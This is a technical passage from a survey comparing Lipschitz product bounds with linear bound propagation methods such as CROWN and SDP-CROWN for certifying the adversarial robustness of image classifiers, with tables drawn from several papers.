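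The possible slack depends on how much a layer's gain varies with direction. The condition number of a square weight matrix, 4 in this example, is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. For purely linear layers, the slack is at most the product of the condition numbers, so eight layers with condition number 1.05 have a slack of at most 1.48. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, have condition number 1 and leave no slack.

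*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for deep linear networks that return their input unchanged, the product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant of 1 only if every weight matrix has condition number 1. These are also the weights that minimise the product bound. In this simple setting, minimising the bound while keeping the function fixed therefore removes the gap between the bound and the true constant.

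Activations can also make the bound looser. Kuang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that computes $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$, followed by one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product bound is a million, but the output is always zero. Many Lipschitz-constrained networks replace ReLU with MinMax, which takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value, then the smaller. Since MinMax only reorders values, it doesn't shrink small changes.

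The product bound can also differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it can greatly increase the product of the norms. A loss that depends only on the outputs is the same for both versions, so minimizing it does not favor the one with the smaller bound. Adding the bound to the loss gives that version the lower loss.

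### Measured constants

Leino and colleagues add the bound to the loss by giving the network one extra class, with score

$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{j\ne y}\bigl(f_j(x)+\varepsilon K_{yj}\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the predicted class and $K_{yj}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of its margin over class $j$. If $y$ still has the highest score, the prediction is certified at radius $\varepsilon$. The extra class is never the correct label, so a standard classification loss penalises the network when a training image is misclassified or uncertified. Because $K_{yj}$ comes from the layers' spectral norms, training can reduce this penalty by enlarging the margins or by shrinking the norms.

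The table gives the constants that *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* reports for networks with and without this training. The lower bounds come from using optimisation to search for steep parts of the function, so the true global constant should lie between the global lower bound and the product bound. The local figure is an average over balls around the test images.

| Data set | Training | Product bound | Global constant, lower bound | Local constant, mean lower bound |
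|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST | For the bound | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | For the bound | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | For the bound | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the product bound is about 11,000 times the global lower bound for the standard network and 1.4 times for the constrained one. Spread evenly over the eight layers, these ratios are factors of 3.2 and 1.05 per layer. The ratios are upper limits on the slack, because the searches may have missed steeper regions.

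Slack in the product bound is only part of why the standard network is hard to certify. If the figures are treated as Lipschitz constants of the margin, certifying an l2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin above 1.7 million with the standard network's product bound and above 2.2 with the constrained network's. Even with the standard network's exact global constant, which is at least 1,100, the margin would have to exceed 155. Brau and colleagues argue more generally that a better estimate of the constant does not move the decision boundary away from the inputs, so training has to do that as well.

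The standard CIFAR-10 network isn't robust on many images, so no valid bound can certify them. It keeps only 31.9% accuracy under PGD at this radius. But at radius 0.3 on MNIST, a standard network keeps 96.9% accuracy under attack and still has a certified accuracy of 0.0%. That network may well be robust on most images, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

The gap in the table does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the constrained networks use MinMax and the paper's other networks use ReLU. The upper bounds also depend on an iterative estimate of each spectral norm, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that this way of computing Lipschitz bounds is not guaranteed to be sound. Leino and colleagues run the iteration to convergence before certifying, so any error is probably tiny compared with differences of several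 orders of magnitude, but a formal proof needs a guaranteed upper bound.

Later evidence also fits the idea that slack grows with depth. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of slack ranging from about $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$. For a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, they calculate a product bound of 26.78. Rescaling the neurons without changing the function lowers it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming gives 17.88 in just under five minutes, so the original product bound is at least 1.5 times too large. Rescaling alone gives over half of the slower method's improvement.

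They also trained MNIST classifiers under ten limits on the Lipschitz constant. Sandwich, one of the architectures compared, guarantees its limit through a tighter, semidefinite bound. A plain ReLU network held to its product bound reached a lower training loss than Sandwich at the three loosest limits, between about 60 and 100, but at the strictest limit, 10, its loss was 7.5 times Sandwich's. Replacing each ReLU with a cosine and a sine, which together preserve the length of small changes, gave the lowest loss of all the methods tested at seven of the ten limits. A crude bound can therefore be good enough for training if the architecture keeps it close to the network's true Lipschitz constant, but training loss is only indirect evidence about certified accuracy.

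The constraint lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.7% for the standard network to 77.0% for the constrained network of Leino and colleagues. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, attribute part of this kind of loss to the remaining slack in the bound, since forcing a loose bound down to a target makes the network flatter than the target requires.

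### A global constant is enough in principle

A local Lipschitz constant is never larger than the global one, so certification with a single global constant might seem bound to lose some images. Leino and colleagues prove that it need not. Suppose that a two-class classifier predicts by the sign of its score $f(x)$, and let $S$ be a finite set of inputs that can all be certified at radius $\varepsilon$ with their local constants $K_L$:

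$$|f(x)|>\varepsilon K_L(x,\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every }x\in S.$$

Then some function $g$ makes the same predictions on $S$ and has a global constant $K_G$ small enough that $|g(x)|>\varepsilon K_G$ for every $x$ in $S$.

The proof constructs $g$ from distances. Two members of $S$ with different predictions must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within $\varepsilon$ of both, and $f$ would have to give it both labels. The proof then gives every point in space the label of its nearest member of $S$. The boundary between the two labels is more than $\varepsilon$ away from every member. The value $g(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to this boundary divided by $\varepsilon$, positive on one side and negative on the other. The slope of $g$ is never more than $1/\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon K_G$ is at most 1, while $|g(x)|$ exceeds 1 everywhere on $S$.

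For example, let $S$ contain the numbers 0 and 1 with opposite labels, and let $\varepsilon=0.4$. Then $g(x)=(x-0.5)/0.4$ has slope 2.5 and equals −1.25 at 0 and 1.25 at 1. Dividing 1.25 by 2.5 gives a certified radius of 0.5, which is the exact distance from each point to the boundary. A similar construction works for more than two classes.

The theorem covers only a finite list of inputs on which $f$ is already certifiably robust, and $g$ agrees with $f$ only on that list. Elsewhere, $g$ copies the label of the nearest listed input, which may be a poor way to classify new images. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find a network like $g$. The theorem also uses the true global constant, but the certificate must use a computable upper bound, which may still be too loose.

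The function $g$ has the same slope everywhere, so its local and global constants are equal. In the trained networks that Leino and colleagues measured, the average lower bound on the local constant is between 6% and 35% of the product bound. They estimate that replacing the product bound with the global lower bound would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The result would not be a valid certificate, but it indicates how much certified accuracy might be lost to the remaining slack in the product bound.

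### Orthogonal layers do not keep boxes small

Orthogonal layers suit the product bound because they map a ball to a ball of the same radius. Interval bound propagation can still loosen at each of these layers. Suppose a layer rotates two values by 45 degrees, and each value can change by up to $r$. Each output is a sum or difference of the inputs divided by $\sqrt2$, so it can change by up to $\sqrt2\,r$. Interval bound propagation keeps only these new ranges, so the next rotation widens them by a factor of $\sqrt2$ again. After 20 layers, the box is $(\sqrt2)^{20}=1{,}024$ times as wide as at the start, but the ball has the same radius and the product bound is still exact.

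The widening can be larger in wide layers. An orthogonal layer may contain a neuron with $n$ equal weights of $1/\sqrt n$, whose range is $\sqrt n$ times as wide as the range of each input. With 100 inputs, one layer can widen a range tenfold. The identity matrix is also orthogonal but widens nothing.

Back-substitution avoids this loss completely while all neurons stay on, because it multiplies the matrices together before calculating a range. Twenty rotations by 45 degrees amount to two and a half full turns, so the composed matrix reverses the sign of both values and the factor of 1,024 disappears.

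Unstable neurons reintroduce part of the loss. In the previous section's 100-input example, the true minimum and the product bound are both −10. Interval bounds give −100 and back-substitution gives −55, which removes only half of the excess. Dividing that network's equal weights by 10 would make them a possible row of an orthogonal matrix without changing the ratios between the bounds.

A network can therefore be ideal for the product bound and poor for linear bounds, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal.

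### Interval-trained networks can defeat CROWN

Training can also favour one form of bound propagation over another. In interval training, the loss includes the lower bound on the margin from interval bound propagation. CROWN is usually much tighter than intervals on ordinary networks, but researchers found that it could be much looser on interval-trained ones.

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, traced the problem to the bounding lines. They tested an interval-trained CIFAR-10 network under l-infinity perturbations of 8/255. Full CROWN needed more than the 12 GB of memory on their graphics card, so they used three variants that need less. CROWN-IBP computes the hidden ranges with intervals and back-substitutes only from the final margin. LBP carries linear bounds forward one layer at a time, and CROWN-LBP adds a full back-substitution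 at the end. The table lists certified accuracies calculated from their error rates.

| Method | Mean margin bound, CROWN's usual lines | Certified accuracy | Mean margin bound, lower line at 0 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 2.13 | 29.90% | 2.13 | 29.90% |
| CROWN-IBP | −12.0 | 14.34% | 2.15 | 29.99% |
| LBP | −245,860 | 0.00% | 2.13 | 29.95% |
| CROWN-LBP | −151,630 | 0.01% | 2.15 | 30.02% |

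In the table's second pair of columns, only the lower lines of unstable neurons change. For an input range from −1 to 1.5, CROWN's usual lower line has slope 1 and falls to −1 at the left end, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Interval bounds keep the lower limit at 0. Later layers can magnify the negative outputs that CROWN's line allows.

Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN is never looser than intervals when the lower line is 0 for every unstable neuron. The gain is small on this network because interval training leaves most neurons permanently off, and both methods are exact for those neurons. In a normally trained network, Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable and that CROWN's usual lines generally gave tighter bounds than lines fixed at 0. So the best rule for choosing lines also depends on how the network was trained. Alpha-CROWN optimises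 the slopes, so it can set them to 0 where that helps.

### How training affects comparisons

When researchers compare certification methods, they often train a separate network for each one. A higher certified accuracy may then come from a better training objective, an easier architecture or a tighter bound. For example, Leino and colleagues report higher certified accuracy with a global bound than an earlier method achieved with local bounds in both training and certification. They suggest that their bound, though looser, provides a better training objective.

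Even when both methods are run on the same network, the result depends on how that network was trained. In Salman and colleagues' MNIST tests, Wong and Kolter's bound came close to the exact solver only on the network trained with that bound. Huang and colleagues likewise trained networks with a local Lipschitz bound, which becomes tighter when neurons stay constant near an image. This training let them leave more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices out of the calculation.

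Using a standard network also biases the comparison, because ordinary training does nothing to limit the product bound's slack. A method that fails on a standard network may still work well on one trained for it. Near-zero certified accuracy is weak evidence that a network is fragile if the network was trained for a different method. On Lyu and colleagues' network, LBP with CROWN's usual lines certified no images, while plain intervals proved almost 30% of them correct and robust.

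## Both bounds run on the same networks

Running both certificates on the same trained network removes the differences in architecture and training that complicate most published comparisons. Chiu and colleagues did this in 2025 for nine small ReLU networks under l2 perturbations, and added five more networks in a 2026 paper. The first nine had been trained to keep the product of their spectral norms small, and the product bound certified more images than alpha-CROWN on all nine. On the other five, which are standard networks, the product bound certified no images and alpha-CROWN certified at most 5%.

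### Tests on ordinary networks in 2018

Early work on linear bounds used the Lipschitz certificate as a baseline. Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin's radii with those from a global Lipschitz constant, which they call Op-norm. Their smallest networks had two or three layers of 20 neurons, and the larger ones had two to seven layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons. They concluded that their bounds were much better than Op-norm's. Fast-Lin's radii were usually within about 10% of those from much slower linear programs.

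Fast-Lip, a Lipschitz certificate that did well in the same experiments, bounds the local Lipschitz constant using the same neuron ranges as Fast-Lin. In a network with one hidden layer, each entry of the margin's gradient is a sum over hidden neurons. A neuron adds the product of its incoming and outgoing weights when it is on and nothing when it is off. Neurons that stay on throughout the ball add a fixed amount. Unstable neurons may or may not add their products, so the entry lies between the fixed amount plus all their negative products and the fixed amount plus all their positive ones. Fast-Lip takes the largest possible absolute value of each entry, and the norm of the vector of these values bounds the local constant. For deeper networks, it repeats the calculation layer by layer.

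The one-input network $1+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5)-9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5)$ shows how much the ranges help. The gradient is 1 up to radius 5, so with a margin of 6 Fast-Lip certifies a radius of 5, compared with 0.32 for the product bound and 5.1 for linear bounds. Once the neurons become unstable, Fast-Lip can only bound the gradient between −9 and 10, and the resulting Lipschitz constant of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.6.

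Weng and colleagues report that Fast-Lip, like Fast-Lin, came within a factor of two to three of the exact answer on the small networks. So dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant can work on ordinary networks, but it fails when the constant has to hold for all inputs and comes from multiplying norms.

### Nine networks trained for a small constant

For the 2025 comparison, Chiu and colleagues took nine architectures from earlier papers, including the one by Leino and colleagues, and retrained each network to have a small product bound. They first trained a network with the usual classification loss, then trained a new copy from scratch to imitate its outputs, adding the spectral norm to the loss as a penalty. Their stated aim was to make every network 1-Lipschitz, but a penalty doesn't guarantee that. The products listed in the 2026 paper range from 0.79 to 5.13, and six of the nine are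 above 1.

Each verifier ran on the first 200 test images, with one fixed radius per network. Alpha-CROWN optimised its slopes for 300 steps, and beta-CROWN could search for up to 300 seconds per image. Everything ran on a single V100 graphics card. The table gives certified accuracies in percent and hidden neuron counts calculated from the layer sizes. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming to compute a tighter upper bound on the global constant than the product of norms. Its column shows the most precise setting that finished. The last column is the best relaxation that treats each neuron separately, with every range computed the same way. A dash means the method was too slow to run.

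| Network | Hidden neurons | Radius | Attack ceiling | Product bound | LipSDP | alpha-CROWN | beta-CROWN | Full linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 200 | 1.0 | 54 | 29 | 30.5 | 1.5 | 36 | 9 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 4,804 | 0.3 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 0 | 16 | 10 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 48,064 | 0.3 | 84 | 77 | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 6,244 | 24/255 | 55.5 | 39 | 39 | 7.5 | 20 | – |
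| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 16,634 | 24/255 | 59.5 | 33 | – | 0 | 3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 2,568 | 24/255 | 47 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | 24/255 | 52.5 | 33 | 33.5 | 6 | 17.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 6,756 | 24/255 | 50.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 22.5 | 30.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 62,464 | 8/255 | 72.5 | 47.5 | – | 2.5 | 5 | – |

The product bound beats alpha-CROWN by 12 to 77.5 percentage points. On the largest network, CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, it certifies 47.5% of the images, compared with 2.5% for alpha-CROWN. It also beats beta-CROWN on every network except the MNIST MLP, though on CNN-C the margin is only two of 200 images, or one percentage point.

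Poorly chosen lines do not explain these results. The full linear program keeps the l2 limit on the input and uses the best possible ranges, yet it trails the product bound by 20 points on the MLP, 67.5 on MNIST ConvSmall and 12 on CNN-C, where it certifies no more than alpha-CROWN. The same happened in the 100-input example.

LipSDP can remove little of the product bound's slack on these networks. It raises certified accuracy by at most two points on the six networks where it finished. The product bound's certified accuracy is still 7 to 26.5 points below the attack ceiling, and nearly all of that gap is due to looseness in the bound. In the 2026 paper, a hybrid of the two kinds of certificate came within two points of the ceiling on all nine networks, so most of the images that the product bound misses are robust. A constant that holds over the whole input space is probably too pessimistic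 near those images. Some of the loss may also be slack that LipSDP failed to remove, since it gives only an upper bound on the global constant.

Comparing the two bounds at a single radius per network could be misleading, because their ranking can change with the radius. Chiu and colleagues therefore also computed average margin bounds over a range of radii for the MLP and for the ConvSmall and ConvLarge networks on CIFAR-10. Alpha-CROWN's bound was extremely loose in almost all cases and dropped fastest on ConvLarge. The full linear program improved on it only slightly where it could run, and the product bound was tighter than both. They attribute the product bound's advantage to the training, which gave all three networks small global Lipschitz constants.

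ConvLarge on CIFAR-10 has the most striking figures in the table, but also the least typical setting. Its product of norms is 5.13, over three times that of any other network in the group, and its radius is a third of that used for the other CIFAR-10 networks. The paper gives no reason for the smaller radius. A larger radius would have lowered the product bound's 47.5%, but it could hardly have helped alpha-CROWN, which was already at only 2.5%.

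### Why branch and bound wins on the smallest network

On the MNIST MLP, beta-CROWN certifies 36% of the images and the product bound certifies 29%. Beta-CROWN's advantage comes entirely from splitting neurons. Without splitting, alpha-CROWN certifies 1.5%, and even the full linear program certifies only 9%.

The MLP has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. In a network this small, splitting can remove much of the total error within the time limit. Most of the convolutional networks have thousands of hidden neurons. On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, which has more than 62,000, beta-CROWN gains only 2.5 points over alpha-CROWN, compared with 34.5 on the MLP. CNN-C has the second-fewest neurons, and beta-CROWN nearly matches the product bound on it.

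The number of neurons doesn't fully explain the gap between the two bounds. The two ConvSmall networks are almost the same size, but beta-CROWN is 61.5 points behind the product bound on MNIST and 15.5 behind on CIFAR-10. The MNIST radius is about three times as large, which probably makes more neurons unstable, and the product bound also leaves little room for improvement on MNIST. Neither paper reports how many neurons were unstable, so this explanation is partly untested.

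The MLP, which is the exception, suits splitting and is also a hard case for the product bound. Its radius of 1.0 is more than three times that of the other MNIST networks, and the margin the product bound needs grows in proportion to the radius.

Two extensions of beta-CROWN add cutting planes, extra linear constraints that rule out combinations of neuron values that cannot occur together. GCP-CROWN certifies 41% on the MLP and BICCOS certifies 38%, so the MLP remains an exception when the search method changes. On the other eight networks, neither method certifies more images than the product bound, though BICCOS comes within one image of it on CNN-C. Chiu and colleagues had added the l2 limit to the programs that generate the cuts, so that the cuts would reflect the ball and not just the box around it. The 2026 paper nevertheless drops GCP-CROWN on the grounds that it cannot generate proper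 cuts for l2 perturbations, which makes the 41% less reliable than the other figures.

The 2026 paper repeats the comparison with RTX 4090 graphics cards and a 150-second time limit. Alpha-CROWN's accuracy is unchanged on all nine networks. Beta-CROWN's changes by at most one point except on the MLP, where it rises from 36% to 39%. The product bound's accuracy and running times are both identical to those in the earlier paper, despite the different hardware. Chiu and colleagues probably copied these results, so they do not count as a second measurement.

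### Five standard networks

The five standard networks come from earlier work on verification, including the convex-barrier paper by Salman and colleagues. Two were trained normally, and three were trained on attacked images. The MNIST networks have the same layer sizes as the retrained ConvSmall, and the CIFAR-10 networks have the same layer sizes as the retrained CNN-A. The table groups networks by architecture, so only the training and the radius differ within a group. All accuracies are percentages from the 2026 paper.

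| Data set | Training | Product of norms | Radius | Clean accuracy | Attack ceiling | Product bound | alpha-CROWN | beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small constant | 1.14 | 0.3 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0 | 16.5 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1,132 | 0.15 | 98.5 | 98 | 0 | 3 | 29.5 |
| MNIST | On attacked images | 514 | 0.25 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small constant | 0.99 | 24/255 | 62 | 55.5 | 39 | 7.5 | 20 |
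| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 325 | 8/255 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 0 | 5 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | On attacked images (Adv) | 632 | 32/255 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | On attacked images (Adv4) | 446 | 32/255 | 60.5 | 53 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

The ranking of the two bounds reverses within each group, so architecture can't be the cause. On the MNIST architecture, the product bound certifies 77.5% with small-constant training, far more than beta-CROWN. It certifies nothing with the other two kinds of training, where beta-CROWN is slightly or clearly ahead. The radii also differ, but on MNIST both standard networks had a smaller radius than the retrained one, which should have made them easier to certify.

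The product bound is far from certifying the standard networks. A margin of $\sqrt2$ times the product of norms times the radius is always enough for a certificate. That margin is 0.13 for CNN-A with small-constant training and 112 for the Adv network with the same layers. Among the five standard networks, the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training comes closest, at 14.4, but no test image had a margin that large. On the MNIST network with ordinary training, an image with a margin of 10 would be guaranteed a radius of only about 0.006, while the tested radius is 0.15.

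Linear bounds certify more than the product bound on these networks, but mostly by small amounts. Alpha-CROWN certifies between 0% and 5%, and on the MNIST network trained on attacked images it ties with the product bound at zero. Beta-CROWN certifies between 2.5% and 29.5%, against ceilings of 53% to 98.5%. BICCOS adds one percentage point on each network. The looseness that limits linear bounds on the retrained networks therefore also limits them here, and the product bound certifies less mainly because its constants are hundreds of times larger.

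The low figures for linear bounds also depend on the radius. Chiu and colleagues plotted average margin bounds against the radius and found that the methods were relatively close at small radii, but that alpha-CROWN's bound then fell much faster than that of their new hybrid. This is expected in theory, since few neurons are unstable in a small ball. At smaller radii than those in the table, alpha-CROWN would certify more of these images. The dependence on radius also makes the results compatible with those from 2018, when Weng and colleagues let each method find its own radius instead of testing at one chosen in advance.

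Training on attacked images made the CIFAR-10 architecture harder to fool but not easy to certify. The Adv network keeps 63.5% accuracy under attack at 32/255, while the small-constant network keeps 55.5% at the smaller radius of 24/255. But the product bound proves 39% of images robust on the small-constant network, while beta-CROWN proves 12.5% on the Adv network. The two attack-trained networks have higher products of norms than the ordinarily trained one, though different groups trained the networks. Choosing the small-constant network over the Adv network means giving up some accuracy and measured robustness so that more images can be proved robust.

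The published totals limit how much a verifier could gain by running both bounds on every image. Alpha-CROWN certifies no images on three of the nine retrained networks, and on each of the other six it can add at most 11 points to the product bound's total before reaching the attack ceiling. On the five standard networks, the product bound certifies no images. A verifier could do slightly better by keeping the higher bound for each rival class, because one bound may rule out some classes and the other the rest. Neither paper reports how many images both bounds certify or tries this combination.

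### Two results that cannot both be right

The figures for the MNIST MLP are inconsistent. In the 2025 paper, a semidefinite-programming verifier called BM-Full certifies 53% of the images at radius 1.0, where the attack ceiling is 54%. The 2026 paper gives a ceiling of 50.5% for the same network and radius. If both tests used the same 200 images, BM-Full certified at least five images whose classification the later attack changed.

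The two papers almost certainly used the same network, and probably the same images. The 2026 paper says that it took its networks, radii and experimental settings from the earlier one, and the alpha-CROWN results in the two papers match throughout. It doesn't state how many images it used, but all its percentages are multiples of 0.5, as they would be for 200 images.

The drop from 54% to 50.5% isn't suspicious by itself, because a stronger attack can legitimately lower the ceiling. If the new ceiling is correct, BM-Full must have accepted some margin bounds that were too high, for example because its numerical solver stopped early. The error could instead be in the newer attack, if it allowed some perturbations longer than 1.0. If BM-Full and the newer attack were tested on different images, there would be no contradiction. Chiu and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

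The comparison between the product bound and beta-CROWN doesn't depend on which ceiling is right, because both are far below either one. The network's true robust accuracy is less certain. BM-Full's result places it at 53% or 54%. If the newer ceiling is right, the 2026 hybrid's certified accuracy would place it between 49.5% and 50.5%. Even when a proof is correct on paper, numerical error or a bug in the code that applies it can make a certified result wrong. Checking every certified image against the strongest available attack would catch some of these errors.

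### Lipschitz bounds and CROWN in conformal prediction

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, also compare Lipschitz bounds with CROWN, but they run each bound on a different network. Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels. It scores how badly each label fits the image and uses a separate calibration set to choose a threshold. The labels that score below the threshold form the set, which contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability, called the coverage, holds on average over images and calibration sets.

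An attack can push the correct label's score above the threshold, so a guarantee that holds under attack needs a bound on how far the score can move. Massena and colleagues use a sigmoid score whose slope is at most $1/(4T)$, where $T$ is a temperature. If each output of the network has Lipschitz constant 1, a perturbation of l2 size $\varepsilon$ moves the score by at most $\varepsilon/(4T)$. CROWN can bound the same movement separately around each image.

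In one experiment, Massena and colleagues bounded how low the coverage of ordinary prediction sets could fall under attack on CIFAR-10. They used 3,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for evaluation. They counted an evaluation image as covered only if the bound proved that its correct label would stay in the set, then corrected the count for sampling error. On average over 20 random splits, the Lipschitz bounds guaranteed higher coverage than CROWN. In another experiment, they enlarged the sets to keep the coverage valid under attack, and their method produced smaller sets than an earlier method that relies on verifiers such as CROWN.

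Massena and colleagues computed the Lipschitz bounds on a network built from 1-Lipschitz layers with orthogonality constraints. For CROWN, they trained a different network, following the earlier method's recipe, so that CROWN could run efficiently. The networks therefore differ in architecture and training as well as in the bound applied to them. They say that part of the advantage in set size comes from training that promotes robustness more effectively. They attribute CROWN's weaker coverage guarantee to its difficulty with larger networks.

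The experiments are good evidence that the whole Lipschitz approach worked better for this task, but they don't show which bound is tighter on a given network. That would require running both bounds on each network. Judging by the fourteen networks above, each bound would probably do worse on the network prepared for the other. Massena and colleagues' guarantees also cover only l2 perturbations, which favour the Lipschitz approach.

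### Who ran the tests, and on which networks

The controlled evidence comes from one research group. Huan Zhang co-authored both papers by Chiu and colleagues as well as the original CROWN paper, so it is unlikely that alpha-CROWN lost because the experimenters ran it badly. But each paper introduces a method that improves on alpha-CROWN and reports networks and radii where the improvement is visible. The retrained networks also suited the 2025 hybrid, which uses the layers' spectral norms. The product bound was only a baseline in both papers, so the group had no obvious reason to favour it. It would still be useful for a group without its own method in the comparison to repeat the experiments, especially with several radii for each network.

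All fourteen networks are small by current standards. The largest has 2.47 million parameters, and none was trained on anything harder than CIFAR-10. The retrained networks are also less accurate than the best Lipschitz-constrained ones. CNN-A classifies 62% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly and ConvLarge 74%, compared with 77% for Leino and colleagues' constrained network.

Neither set of comparisons tests the l-infinity setting, which favours linear bounds. The ranking on the nine retrained networks might well reverse there.

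All fourteen networks also use ReLU, whereas many Lipschitz-constrained networks use sorting activations such as MinMax. Linear bounds can handle MinMax in principle, because the larger of two inputs $a$ and $b$ is $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and the smaller is $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. Each pair then has one ReLU, which is unstable if either input could be the larger one.

A variant of the 100-input example suggests that the weakness under l2 perturbations would remain. The inputs form 50 pairs, the margin is minus the sum of the larger value in each pair, and the inputs range over the l2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. Raising one input in each pair by $1/\sqrt{50}$ gives the lowest margin, $-\sqrt{50}\approx-7.1$. The product bound is the same, since MinMax has constant 1 and the last row has length $\sqrt{50}$. For the linear bound, the difference $a-b$ within each pair ranges from $-\sqrt2$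 to $\sqrt2$, so its chord has height $\sqrt2/2$ at zero. The 50 chords together lower the bound by 35.4, and minimising the remaining linear function over the ball lowers it by another 5, to −40.4. Trained MinMax networks may have fewer pairs this close to equal, but Chiu and colleagues did not measure how many there are in either paper.

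## Methods that use Lipschitz constants inside bound propagation

The product bound gives a ball that contains every value a layer can take, and linear bound propagation gives a box that does the same. The overlap of the ball and the box also contains all these values, so a verifier can use it instead. Several methods since 2020 have used this idea. The latest comes within two percentage points of the attack ceiling on all nine small-constant networks from the previous section. On the five standard networks, where the product bound certified no images and alpha-CROWN at most 5%, it certifies 42% to 96.5%. Most of the images that survived the attacks but that neither method could certify alone are therefore provably robust.

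### Hybrids built for training

*Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) introduced box constraint propagation, which computes a ball and a box for every layer. The ball's radius is the input radius times the product of the spectral norms so far. The next layer's box is the overlap of two boxes, one computed from the current box by interval arithmetic and one drawn around the image of the current ball. At the last hidden layer, the method searches for the lowest margin over the overlap of the ball and the box. It starts at the ball's lowest-margin point, moves any coordinate outside the box back to the box's edge, stretches the other coordinates until the point is on the ball's surface again, and repeats until every coordinate is inside the box. For example, if the margin is the sum of two values, the ball has radius 1 around zero, and the box limits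 the values to ±0.28 and ±1, then the lowest margin is −1.41 over the ball, −1.28 over the box, and −1.24 over their overlap. Lee and colleagues put the resulting worst-case scores into the training loss. They report that the box shortened the worst-case shift in the scores by 25% to 55% on average. Their printed formula for the overlap of two boxes swaps the minimum and maximum, which would still give a sound result but a looser one than either box.

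In box constraint propagation, the ball still grows by the full spectral norm at every layer. A year later, Huang and colleagues reduced this growth by computing the norms separately for each image. They use interval bounds to find ReLUs that stay off for every perturbation in the ball. These neurons output zero, so they can delete each one's row from the preceding weight matrix and its column from the next, then take the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting rows or columns can't increase a spectral norm, so the new product is never larger than the global one. In the one-input network with the extra term $-100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-50)$, the product bound certified a radius of 0.03. Deleting the extra neuron, which is off near zero, raises this to 0.32, still far below the 5.11 from linear bounds. To get more constant neurons, Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU at a learned threshold,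 which makes its output constant above the threshold too, and add a loss term that encourages constant outputs. They adapt MinMax in a similar way.

Both methods use ranges from bound propagation to tighten a Lipschitz certificate. SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) instead uses Lipschitz constants to tighten linear bounds. It also works on networks that are already trained.

### SDP-CROWN keeps the slope and raises the offset

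During back-substitution, the verifier reaches each layer with an expression $c\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z$ holds the inputs to the layer's neurons and $c$ holds the coefficients of their outputs. It replaces this expression with a linear lower bound $g\cdot z+h$. Alpha-CROWN builds the slope $g$ and the offset $h$ from a separate linear bound for each neuron, so the combined bound has to hold over the whole box formed by the neurons' input ranges. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope but computes an offset that only has to be valid inside a ball, which usually allows a higher offset.

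The ball is centred at $\hat z$, the values that the unperturbed image produces at that layer. Its radius $\rho$ is the input radius times the product of the spectral norms up to and including that layer. The paper's printed formula for the centre omits the ReLUs between the weight matrices, which would make some balls invalid. For example, if a neuron receives −1 and passes its output on with weight 1, the next value is 0, but the printed formula gives −1. An implementation therefore has to use the values that the network actually computes.

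Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the new offset as

$$h(g,\lambda)=-\frac12\left(\lambda\bigl(\rho^2-\|\hat z\|_2^2\bigr)+\frac1\lambda\|\phi\|_2^2\right),\qquad \phi_i=\min\{c_i-g_i-\lambda\hat z_i,\;g_i+\lambda\hat z_i,\;0\}.$$

Here $\phi$ has one entry per neuron, and any positive number $\lambda$ gives a valid offset. The verifier needs only one $\lambda$ per layer and optimises it by gradient ascent, along with the slopes of the lower lines.

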